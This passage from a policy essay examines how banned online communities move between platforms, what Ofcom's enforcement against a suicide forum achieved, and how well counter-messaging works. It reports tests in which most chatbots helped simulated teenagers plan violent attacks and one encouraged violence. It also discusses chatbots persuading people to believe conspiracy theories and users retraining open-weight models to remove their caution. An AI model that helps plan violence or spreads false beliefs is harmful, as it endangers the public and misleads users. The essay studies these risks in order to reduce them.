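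The researchers counted how many more new users than usual joined the matching Voat community in the six months after each ban, and assumed that all of these extra users came from Reddit. They used matching usernames on the two sites to estimate how many of them had also stayed on Reddit. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| After the ban | QAnon forum | Forum ridiculing fat people |
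|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, didn't join Voat | 30% | 65% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 29% | 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit, didn't join Voat | 22% | 16% |

About half of the QAnon forum's members joined Voat, compared with about a fifth of the members of the other banned forum. The exact shares are uncertain, since news of the bans may have brought people to Voat who had never belonged to either forum. Monti and colleagues report that the difference remained large when they changed the six-month cut-off or counted only more active members.

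Members of both communities posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but the toxic share of their messages rose from 28 to 36 per cent for QAnon and from 25 to 35 per cent for the other forum. The main exception to the fall in activity was a small group of QAnon followers who had been the most prolific on Reddit and had left it completely. They posted even more on Voat, and the researchers credit them with much of the new community's growth.

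QAnon followers also found each other again. Of the pairs of QAnon users who had commented on the same posts on Reddit, 16.7 per cent did so again on Voat, compared with 9.4 per cent of pairs from the other forum. The researchers shuffled which posts people had commented on and found that chance could explain the 9.4 per cent but not the 16.7 per cent.

Those who stayed on Reddit didn't necessarily give up the subject. About 70 per cent of the remaining QAnon members went on to post in The_Donald, which Reddit restricted less than two years later, and 38 per cent posted in a general conspiracy forum. Only 6 per cent of the other group moved to a forum on a similar topic.

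Voat shut down in December 2020, and some QAnon followers had to move again. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, studied the same bans by comparing what people wrote on Voat in the 90 days before and after each one. Posts and comments in the community that ridiculed fat people rose from 180 to 46,750, while the share that discussed moving between platforms fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent. In the QAnon community, activity rose almost tenfold, but the share that discussed moving barely changed.

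People can therefore move in large numbers without saying much about it, or discuss moving without doing it. When Ahmed tested a keyword search for posts about migration, only about one in five matches was correct, and the search missed 87 per cent of the posts that a human reader counted. Measuring displacement by searching for announcements of departure is likely to give badly wrong results.

### Why some communities survive a move

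These studies reach different results partly because they count different things. Activity on the old platform can collapse while a new site thrives, and a new site can have fewer members but more posts. The communities also differed in ways that probably affected how well they survived.

Preparation seems to help banned communities survive a move. The_Donald's moderators had a backup site ready and months to advertise it, and about half as many people posted there as had posted on Reddit. Incels had less warning, and only about an eighth as many people posted on its new site. Pressure after the move also matters. Nobody kept closing these communities' new sites, whereas jihadists on Telegram kept losing their new channels after 2019.

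How much the community means to its members also matters. Many people in one forum seem to have ridiculed strangers as a casual pastime, while QAnon gave its followers shared lore to study and a role in a struggle against evil. None of these studies covers a typical high-control group, but members of one would probably behave more like the QAnon followers, especially if their family and friends belonged too.

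Some people stay on a new site because they can't return to the old one. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, studied Gettr, a copy of Twitter that attracted the American far right. They compared 454 prominent users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who could still use both sites. On an average day, 53 per cent of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10 per cent of the others. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, bringing many new users, and quit ten days later. Many users who could still use Twitter gradually left Gettr, while the banned users stayed.

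The people who used both Twitter and Gettr were more toxic on Twitter, particularly when they mentioned political opponents, few of whom were on Gettr. This is some evidence against the fear that extremists get worse when they have only each other to talk to. Moving to another site may spare a group's targets some abuse, even if the group's beliefs harden. It helps less when the group harms its own members, as in a self-harm community, because they move with it.

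Closing the site that banned users move to doesn't necessarily keep them off similar ones. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) cites research on Parler, a lightly moderated network that Amazon stopped hosting after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler's users didn't spend less time on fringe platforms overall, probably because they had others to choose from.

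Even a coordinated effort against one site can fail. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu and Hutchings (2023) followed an attempt by several technology companies to force a harassment forum offline. The forum suffered outages for several weeks, but then the campaigners lost interest and its users quickly came back. The researchers doubt that court orders against one service provider after another would work much better unless the authorities could also stop the people who keep such a site running.

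### The suicide forum and Ofcom

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, faced this problem with a forum where people discuss suicide and share methods. The forum reportedly began after Reddit banned a community on the same subject. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, links the new forum to more than 130 deaths in the United Kingdom. We can't use the model to judge whether Reddit's ban reduced harm without knowing how many members moved.

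In April 2025 the forum became the first service Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect British users from illegal content, including content that intentionally encourages or assists suicide. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records what followed. On 1 July the forum blocked visitors with British internet addresses, but its landing page told them how to get round the block until Ofcom intervened. In November the Samaritans, a charity that runs a crisis helpline, found that people in Britain could still reach the forum through a mirror site, a copy at a different address. The mirror went offline within days.

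Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000 in May 2026 and prepared to ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Registered users in Britain could still log in without hiding their location. The forum then blocked those logins, which removed the legal basis for the court order.

Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), published on 20 July, announced that the regulator had no legal options left against the forum. A court can order a block only while a service is breaking the law, and the forum was now keeping out the vast majority of British users. Its US-based provider had not paid its fine, but Ofcom can't seek a block for that reason. Ofcom also can't get an order in advance that would take effect if the forum reopened to Britain, and it has no power to close a website worldwide.

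The forum is still running but is harder to reach from Britain. Major search engines have removed links to it, and Ofcom has told internet providers that they may include suicide material in their content filters. These measures should mainly reduce the number of newcomers, because someone who has never heard of the forum is now less likely to find it during a crisis. Committed members can still mask their location and log in. Ofcom gives no figures for British visits before and after the block, so we don't know how large the reduction is.

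Whether Ofcom should have stronger powers is now in dispute. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) reports that supporters of the law call its enforcement ineffective, while critics think it already causes too much removal of lawful speech and burdens small, low-risk forums. Smith regards slow procedures as part of the trade-off in giving a regulator such broad powers. In this case, it seems reasonable to let Ofcom seek an order that would apply automatically if the block lapsed. The order would target a provider that Ofcom has already found in breach, so small forums that follow the law would have little to fear from it.

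### How much safeguards differ between chatbots

People whom one chatbot refuses or bans can try another. How much that matters depends partly on how much the products differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and followed 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

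In each scenario, the researchers first sent two messages that hinted at violent intentions, then two that asked for practical help, such as where to find a map of a school. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers tried each combination twice, which gave 720 responses, 72 per chatbot.

The chatbots gave usable help about 75 per cent of the time, but the rate varied widely. Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 cases and discouraged violence in 76 per cent. Snapchat's My AI was the only other chatbot that refused more than half the time, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Character.AI, a companion service, encouraged violence outright in seven responses.

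Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, meaning a product built on top of OpenAI's model. ChatGPT itself helped more often than not, so if that description is right, much of a chatbot's caution can come from what a company adds to a model. Kaun (2026), presenting the results for CCDH, argued that Claude's performance proves that safeguards are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them.

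The tests are now a year old. Meta and Microsoft say they have since made fixes, and Google and OpenAI say they have introduced new models, so the percentages are a poor guide to which chatbot is safest today. They also come from scripted requests, so they don't show how each chatbot would have responded to someone who kept rephrasing. But they show that chatbots available at the same time can respond very differently to the same person.

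Claude gave usable help in at most 23 of its 72 cases, or 32 per cent, so a person who moved from Claude to Perplexity would have received about three times as much help. In the displacement model, this makes r about 3. Banning everyone who made such requests would have reduced the total amount of help only if the share who moved to Perplexity, m, was less than about a third. Above that share, Anthropic would have done better to keep the users and go on refusing.

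Nobody knows what the real share would be. Many people presumably have more than one chatbot on their phone, which would make it high. But someone acting on an angry impulse may give up after one refusal, particularly if the chatbot has also tried to talk them out of it. People could also turn to an ordinary search engine, which would answer some of the requests in the tests.

### Character.AI's teenagers and GPT-4o's devotees

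Two recent events could have provided better evidence on how users move between chatbots. On 29 October 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Character.AI would stop under-18s from chatting with its characters. The company first limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then began removing the feature in late November (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). The site was then receiving about 184 million visits a month.

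There appears to be no published count of how many of these teenagers moved to another chatbot. Some may not have left at all. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes its age checks as weak and says users could sign up with a false age. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit discussions among Character.AI users and found people recommending other platforms and sharing tools for moving to them. These discussions show that some users wanted to leave and knew where to go, but, as with Voat, they are a poor measure of how many moved.

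The other event concerned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13 per cent a practical dependence on it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the protest's hashtag from between August 2025 and March 2026.

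No one seems to have published a count of people who left ChatGPT over GPT-4o either. We can't get one from the protest posts, because people who had settled in with another chatbot had less reason to keep asking OpenAI to bring the old model back. One user in Lai's collection wrote that maybe it was time to get used to Gemini, but we can't tell whether they did.

The reaction of GPT-4o's users is useful for estimating m, even though they weren't a banned community and most had done nothing wrong. It suggests that people don't regard all chatbots as interchangeable. Wu cites research on other online services where accumulated data and habits made people less willing to switch. Lai describes an earlier study of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Some of its users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others felt that it had died with the app.

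Better figures will be hard to get. Horta Ribeiro, Monti and their colleagues could follow people between platforms because posts and usernames on Reddit and its rivals were public. Chatbot conversations are private and accounts have no public names, so outside researchers can't match a person's accounts across services. They could instead ask volunteers to share records of the apps they use, starting before a company announces a restriction. They would need many volunteers, since only a few would belong to the groups that matter most here.

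### What open-weight models change

No company can ban someone from their own copy of an open-weight model or read their conversations with it, and no one else's classifier screens those conversations. The user can also train the copy further, which can weaken whatever caution its developer built in. In the suicide forum case, Ofcom had a provider it could fine and a website it could watch, but with a private copy there may be no service to regulate.

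Banned users can run a model themselves, which limits what a ban can achieve, but safeguards on the main products can still help. Running a model takes some skill and effort, and a distressed or impulsive person is less likely to make that effort than someone with a long-standing plan. Safeguards may therefore protect many casual users but do little to stop the most determined, which is roughly what the evidence on hashtag bans suggests.

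An altered model takes no more skill to use than ChatGPT if a small company or a movement puts it behind a simple website. GNET discusses a warning by Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, that terrorists could build chatbots specifically to draw people into extremism. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, already has a chatbot that gives high-risk replies. A service like this could attract newcomers as well as people banned from other chatbots, so the number of bans would be a poor guide to its reach.

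### Moving alone and moving with a community

Members who want to move a forum have to agree on a new place, hear about it and arrive at about the same time, and many drop out. A person who uses a chatbot for information or a piece of writing can switch to another in a minute and lose very little. For that kind of use, m is probably higher than it was for any community on Reddit.

Someone attached to a companion chatbot may be less likely to move to another service, because they would lose months of shared history. Their attachment is something like the ties that held QAnon's followers together, except that one company controls both sides of the relationship. Letting users take their chatbot's memories and character with them would make moving easier. That would help users who want to leave a bad product, but it would also let someone continue a harmful relationship on a service with fewer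 safeguards.

The_Donald's members arrived on their new site together and could reinforce one another's anger. A person who changes chatbots alone has no such audience and recruits nobody by moving. How extreme they become depends more on the new chatbot's replies, so r depends largely on the product. A user who moves to a more careful chatbot could end up better off, which seems unlikely for someone who followed an extremist forum to an unmoderated site.

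People can also leave chatbots for online communities. If a chatbot ends a conversation with someone who wants company in starving themselves, that person may look for a forum whose members will welcome them. A chatbot maker that counted only its own conversations would record this as an improvement. To know whether it helped, the maker also has to consider where the person is likely to go next and whether the chatbot gave them a reason to go somewhere better.

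## Counter-messages and referral to help

Search blocks, suspensions and closures take something away from people without replacing it. Platforms and their partners have also tried to offer people something, usually under the broad name of counter-messaging. This includes adverts beside search results, stories meant to undermine an extremist movement, private messages from trained strangers, and help screens for people who search for self-harm content. Researchers have rarely judged these efforts by the same outcome. Some counted clicks, which show curiosity at most, others asked about attitudes, and only a few found out what people did afterwards.

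### Adverts beside extremist searches

The Redirect Method shows people who search for extremist material an advert that seems to match their search but links to content that argues against extremism. Jigsaw, a sibling company of Google, proposed it, and the British firm Moonshot ran it in North America. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), Moonshot's adverts in 2015 and 2016 led to video playlists with ambiguous titles such as "The Truth About Jihad". The videos featured former extremists, religious figures who opposed violence, and rebuttals of common extremist arguments.

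Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein evaluated the campaign for the American research institute RAND in 2018. About 3.2 per cent of the people who saw the adverts against jihadist content clicked on them, the same as the average for online adverts, compared with 2.2 per cent for the adverts against far-right content. Those who clicked watched the videos for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist.

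Those are respectable numbers for an advert, but Helmus and Klein couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind. Clicks also don't show whether someone is a potential recruit or a student writing an essay. The evaluation suggested adding a phone number or a link to a counsellor, so that interested people could make themselves known, and comparing what people posted before and after clicking. The people who run the method still mostly count views, clicks and watch time, judging by RAN's *The Redirect Method* (2023), a profile from the European Commission's network of practitioners.

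A campaign can do well on those counts and still go wrong. In autumn 2020 Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, sent people who had searched for armed groups to a video by a popular YouTube presenter. He came across as a calm Southern gun owner with progressive views. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021) reported that he had a criminal conviction, regarded anarchy as an ideal and had written that people must be capable of more violence than would-be tyrants. He denied being an extremist and said nobody had asked his permission to use the video. More than 600 people may have watched the video after such a search. Moonshot admitted its vetting had failed.

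Facebook tried something closer to RAND's suggestion. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* (Saltman, Kooti and Vockery, 2023) describes a search module that directed people who looked up white supremacist and neo-Nazi terms to organisations that help people leave such movements. Such a referral is more useful than a playlist to someone who is already having doubts.

### Counter-narratives

A counter-narrative is meant to discredit the story a movement uses to justify violence. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, searched for every experiment that compared a counter-narrative with an alternative and found 19, mostly with school and university students. In the 11 randomised trials they could pool, counter-narratives reduced "risk factors" for radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about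 65 per cent of people who received a counter-narrative would score better than the average person who didn't, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Seven weaker studies, which measured the same people before and after, found almost no change.

The risk factors were mostly prejudices. Participants read about Poles who had rescued Jews, for example, or watched clips of Muslims helping their neighbours, and then rated how threatening or likeable the group seemed. Only three results concerned anything close to violence, and none showed an effect. Those three were about support for American military action in Muslim countries or agreement with extremist statements, neither of which amounts to planning to hurt someone. The review is therefore evidence about the attitudes of people who were mostly never going to join an extremist group.

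Some messages improved one attitude and worsened another. The clips of helpful Muslims made American students more open to contact with Muslims, but also much more likely to say that other people look down on Muslims. Perhaps the clips reminded viewers of the prejudice they were meant to rebut.

*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) covers 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns that had actually run, and rates 21 of the evaluations as low quality. Only three evaluations measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two of these found no difference, and in the third some attitudes improved while others got worse. Several campaigns mainly reached people who already opposed extremist violence. Viewers distrusted campaigns that hid their sponsors, and many made parodies of one called Say No to Terror. Campaign videos also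 use the same keywords as the propaganda they answer, so a recommendation system may show one to people who have watched the other.

### A celebrity campaign that measured behaviour

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a trial in Nigeria, which concerned ethnic hatred rather than recruitment. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users of X who had engaged with hateful posts at least twice. For 20 weeks, they targeted about half of these users, chosen at random, with an advert showing a 42-second video from Nigerian celebrities. X delivered it to 46 per cent of that group.

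Hateful posts fell by 2.5 per cent among everyone chosen to receive the video, compared with the control group, which implies a fall of about 5.5 per cent among those who received it. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted through the following four months. The effect was small, but people did change their behaviour, and X didn't have to remove anything.

The same users also posted 4.6 per cent less overall. Their posts were no less hateful on average, so the adverts may have worked partly by making people use X less. The half of users whose posts had been most hateful to begin with showed no significant change.

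Those users may still have lost some of their audience. The researchers also followed 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. The more of an account's audience the researchers had assigned to the video, the fewer people shared its hateful posts. They estimate that such sharing fell by about half overall. A campaign on a platform can therefore limit a committed person's reach by persuading their audience, but a chatbot maker can't do this because nobody else is in the conversation.

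### How a counter-message backfires

In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read either a paragraph condemning Islamic State or a neutral one about politics. One condemnation described the group's cruelty to civilians, another called its fighters liars and opportunists, and another quoted the Quran. The researchers attributed each to an imam, the US government or an Islamic State defector.

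On average, the condemnations slightly reduced support for Islamic State. But support rose among participants with a high "need for closure", a strong preference for certainty and order that earlier research had linked to radical views. The researchers attribute this to reactance, in which people who feel that someone is trying to limit what they may think often defend their freedom by holding their views more firmly. They conclude that governments should stop using counter-narratives altogether.

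Their data can't support a conclusion that broad. They measured need for closure by agreement with two statements, one of them "I dislike unpredictable situations", and most people who dislike unpredictable situations will never support a terrorist group. The answers also look odd, because average support for Islamic State was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant no agreement at all, in a sample where half the people had a postgraduate degree. Some participants probably answered carelessly. But reactance is well established in other kinds of persuasion, and the possibility that a message hardens the people it is meant for is serious enough to test for every time.

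### Private messages to strangers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tried a more personal approach, with funding from Facebook. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes how the institute searched Facebook for people who publicly supported extremist violence and then wrote to them privately. Software narrowed down the candidates, and staff checked a sample by hand. The senders were former extremists, survivors of attacks and professional counsellors. The lower rows of the table are calculated from the percentages in the report.

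| Stage | People (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Repeatedly engaged with extremist pages | 42,000 |
| Flagged by software for violent or dehumanising language | 7,000 |
| Analysed further | 1,600 |
| Selected by staff as candidates | 800 |
| Received a message | 560 |
| Replied | 110 |
| Exchanged five or more messages | 75 |
| Showed a sign of positive impact | 7 or 8 |

A reply rate of one in five is high for unexpected messages from strangers, and about two-thirds of those who replied kept talking. The most successful sender got replies from 46 per cent of the people contacted, and one conversation lasted more than 500 exchanges.

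The final row of the table is much less impressive. Davey and colleagues counted a positive impact if a person only showed interest in talking offline, or suggested that the conversation had changed their views or their conduct online, so they measured engagement and self-reports. They had no comparison group, and some people will say they have been given something to think about just to end a conversation politely. But if the seven or eight people had really changed, the programme might still have been worth its cost, because they had openly supported violence and few other measures reach such people.

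The senders did best when they answered immediately, kept a casual or reflective tone and talked openly about extremism. The approach also carries risks that an advert doesn't. A programme may contact someone who isn't an extremist, or interfere with a police investigation. In a country with brutal security services, being identified as a candidate could put someone at risk of torture.

### Why former members carry the message

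Many of these programmes rely on former members, who know what recruiters promise and can describe what happened after they joined. Supporters can't dismiss them as ignorant outsiders. Former members also show by example that leaving is possible.

The evidence for using former members is fairly good, though none of it concerns behaviour. Bélanger and colleagues found that a defector was the most effective source, although the content of the message mattered more than its source. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's programme, former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply, but they held the fewest conversations because they had other work to do. Survivors of attacks were better at keeping a conversation going. In the campaigns that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, audiences mostly found former members authentic, but some viewers called them weak or thought they showed no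 remorse.

A chatbot can tell a member who is doubting their group what former members have written and where to read it, but it shouldn't pretend to have belonged to a group itself. It can also acknowledge that the group probably calls those former members liars, and let the member compare the accounts.

### Help screens and short exercises for self-harm

A help screen like the one TikTok shows for #SkinnyTok is useful only if people act on it, and many don't.

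Koko, an American non-profit organisation, has tried to find out why people may not use crisis services. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko's app whose posts were flagged by software as signs of a crisis. All received details of crisis services. Some, chosen at random, also went through a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using a service and responded to the reason they gave.

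Only about 22 per cent of people in crisis said they were very likely to use the services they were referred to. The most common reasons they gave against using them were that they just wanted to chat and that their thoughts were too intense. A few hours later, people who had been through an exchange that addressed such reasons were 23 per cent more likely to report having used a service. The follow-up measured behaviour, but it relied on self-reports, and fewer than half answered it. Even so, the result suggests that a referral works better when it addresses a person's reasons for ignoring it, which a conversation can do more easily than a static screen.

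Koko also offers exercises that people can finish on the spot. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, tested three that take five to eight minutes each. Users rated their hopelessness, self-hate and desire to stop self-harming before and after the exercise. The study had no control group, so any improvement could have come from a bad moment passing rather than from the exercise. The ratings also cover only how people felt that day, not whether they hurt themselves less in the following weeks.

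*Evidence that implementation intentions reduce self‐harm in the community*, a randomised trial of a different exercise, did examine self-harm itself. It recruited adults who had self-harmed in the previous three months, partly through adverts on social media. The experimental group linked situations in which they tended to hurt themselves to things they could do instead. The trial found that the exercise reduced self-harm. However, these people had volunteered for a study about self-harm, and someone shown the same exercise while searching online may close it.

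Researchers do not yet know whether a human professional adds anything to a list of resources. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial designed to compare the two.

### Arguing with a chatbot

*The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) points out that most online counter-messaging consists of a single contact, such as a click on an advert, and can't adapt to the person or build trust over time (P/CVE is preventing and countering violent extremism). A chatbot can ask someone why they find jihad attractive and respond to that reason in as much detail as they will tolerate, whereas the makers of a video have to guess the reason.

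In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory with some participants and to discuss something unrelated with others. Among participants whose theory it argued against, belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and judged more than 99 per cent of them true.

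That is an unusually large and lasting result for a short conversation. It held even for people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world. Few of these people, it seems, had ever met someone who knew the details of their particular theory and would patiently go through them. That seems more likely than what psychologists had often assumed, which is that such people believe for emotional reasons and won't listen to evidence.

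Later experiments by overlapping teams support that reading. *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that it made little difference whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a human expert. *Just the Facts* (Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect disappeared when the model was told to persuade without factual evidence.

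Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had people discuss a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version argued for the theory nearly as readily as one whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

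*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, that the techniques that made models more persuasive on political questions also tended to make them less accurate. A company that trained its chatbot to win as many arguments against extremism as possible could therefore end up with one that invented facts. That would be wrong in itself, and a group's leaders could use a single invented fact to discredit everything else the chatbot had told a member.

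### Volunteers and committed members

Participants in such experiments are survey panelists who have agreed to discuss a belief for money. They can change their minds without having to change anything else in their lives. A member of a high-control group has far more to lose, and so has good reason not to look closely at the evidence. Unlike most survey participants, the member also goes back to people who will answer each doubt the same evening.

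Many of the beliefs that hold a group together can't be checked the way a claim about the moon landings can. No document settles whether a teacher is enlightened or whether God wants a holy war. A chatbot could probably do some good on claims that can be checked, such as where the money goes, what the leader did before founding the group and whether past prophecies came true. For someone who is starving herself, false beliefs may be a small part of the problem, and arguing with her about nutrition could easily become a contest she is determined to win.

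Results from outside survey panels also give reason for caution. In Nigeria, the celebrity videos had no clear effect on the most hateful half of users. Four out of five people whom the Institute for Strategic Dialogue contacted never replied. Blasiak notes that chatbots remain largely untested against violent extremism, so nobody yet knows how far the conspiracy results would apply to people who belong to a movement.

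How the conversation starts also matters. The institute's senders approached strangers on Facebook who hadn't asked for anything. A member who asks a chatbot whether the leader might be wrong has raised the subject and wants an answer, and in that respect is more like the volunteers in Costello's experiments. A member who asks the same chatbot for a recipe hasn't raised the subject, and would be justified in resisting if it began to question their faith.

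### Referral and ThroughLine

Today's assistants usually refer users to help after detecting signs of risk. Anthropic's *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users* (December 2025) describes a small classifier that scans conversations with Claude as they happen. If it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a banner lists ways to reach a person by phone or chat. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and, since September 2025, may notify them when the teenager seems to be at risk of self-harm.

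OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a small company in New Zealand, to connect users to outside services, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, published in April 2026. ThroughLine keeps a constantly checked list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When an AI system flags someone, ThroughLine matches them with an available service nearby that is staffed by people. It has done this for self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders.

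ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, told Reuters that he wants it to cover violent extremism as well. He was in talks with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate that followed the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. The initiative would guide ThroughLine in building a chatbot for people who show signs of extremism, which would probably work alongside referrals to human services. ThroughLine was testing the technology in April but hadn't set a release date. An adviser to the Christchurch Call also hoped to offer it to parents and to moderators of gaming forums.

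Taylor's reason is that people tell a chatbot things they are too embarrassed to tell anyone else. If the chatbot shuts down the conversation, he said, "no one knows that happened, and that person might still be without support."

Henry Fraser, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the success of a referral may depend on the services people are sent to and how well those services follow up. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025) reviewed research on counter-extremism programmes that assign a caseworker to someone at risk, and concluded that their effectiveness remains poorly understood. Trust and the caseworker's expertise seem to matter for running these programmes well, and a chatbot can't provide either for them.

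### How well models handle high-risk conversations

A chatbot has to recognise that someone is in danger before it can refer them to help, and current models are mostly good at that. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, with different instructions and reasoning times. Each configuration went through the same 200 simulated conversations, 160 of which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Another model played the user, who might reveal the danger only gradually over as many as 20 turns.

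GPT-4o then marked the transcripts against a scheme that the researchers had checked with six clinicians. It matched the clinicians' agreed answers on 94 per cent of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89 per cent. The researchers take this to mean that GPT-4o applied the scheme more consistently than the clinicians did. But the comparison favours GPT-4o, because agreed answers even out individual clinicians' slips, which still lower the match between any two clinicians.

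The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Scores for risk exploration, which covers whether the model finds out how serious and immediate the danger is, what is making it worse and what might protect the person, were lower and varied far more. They averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. Weaker models could sound kind without asking about any of this. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on a combined measure of judgement and exploration, with 96.

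Telling models to act like a therapist helped some of the weakest ones but made almost no difference on average. Letting them reason for longer didn't help on average either. So a company can't assume that one well-written instruction will fix a poor model, and has to test the exact combination of model and instructions it plans to release.

K-Bench has no cases about cults or extremism. The closest cases are on domestic violence, where, as in a cult, one person may control another's money, movements and friendships. Models scored slightly lower on these than on the other risks, averaging 89 compared with 92 for self-harm. Perhaps fear of a partner is easier to miss than a statement about wanting to die. A member of a controlling group might be even harder to recognise, because they may speak of the leader with love.

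We also learn less from the test about referral than about the conversation before it. Some simulated conversations reached their 20-turn limit before the model offered safety planning or referral, and the scoring didn't penalise this. The researchers tested the models without the banners and helpline lists that companies add. They also note that a general-purpose chatbot usually can't confirm where someone is, contact a service for them or find out whether they got help. Those tasks need a human service that has agreed to take over.

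### Surveillance, preaching and the wrong helpline

The practitioners Blasiak's team interviewed wanted chatbots to help people reach human support, not replace it. They worried about who would run such a system and what would happen to the information people shared with it. Here too, people might stay silent if they feared being reported to the police. As of April, ThroughLine hadn't decided whether its tool would alert the authorities about dangerous users, but Taylor said it would consider whether an alert could make someone more dangerous.

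The worry is fair, but it applies more to reporting users than to referring them to help, since a company can show someone a list of services without passing on their name or what they wrote. The company should tell users plainly what staff can read and when it would contact anyone. It should also handle the rare cases that involve a serious threat to others separately from ordinary offers of help. If the same banner is used for both, people will reasonably assume that clicking on it means admitting guilt.

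Another objection is that chatbots will preach. People who ask about fasting, the afterlife or the rules of an unfamiliar church mostly want to know about those things, and a warning about radicalisation would insult them. It might also seem to confirm a recruiter's claim that outsiders despise the faith. Blasiak's practitioners feared that people would feel manipulated by a pushy or covert chatbot, and that one badly timed message could permanently put someone off seeking help.

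A chatbot can avoid much of this by answering the question first and offering a challenge only where the person has asked for one or is planning to hurt somebody. Open disagreement is less manipulative than steering, and the institute's senders did better when they mentioned extremism explicitly. If a user says that unbelievers deserve to die, the chatbot can say that it disagrees, explain why and ask what led them to that view, without having to pretend to be neutral or a friend.

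The hardest objection to answer is that existing helplines don't suit people leaving a group. A suicide helpline can keep someone alive through the night, but the volunteer may never have heard of shunning and may suggest calling the family, who all belong to the group. A person leaving might need somewhere to sleep, advice about custody of their children, or a conversation with someone who left the same church. Notifying a teenager's parents could do harm if the parents enforce the leader's rules.

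Few services specialise in helping people leave cults, and ThroughLine's existing categories don't include it. Domestic violence services are probably the nearest substitute, since their staff know how to plan a safe departure from someone who controls a person's money and checks their phone. In countries with a charity that knows about cults, such as Inform in Britain, a chatbot could suggest it by name. It would also help if the chatbot asked, before giving out any number, whether anyone else would see the call on the phone bill.

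## Wrongful removal and needless refusal

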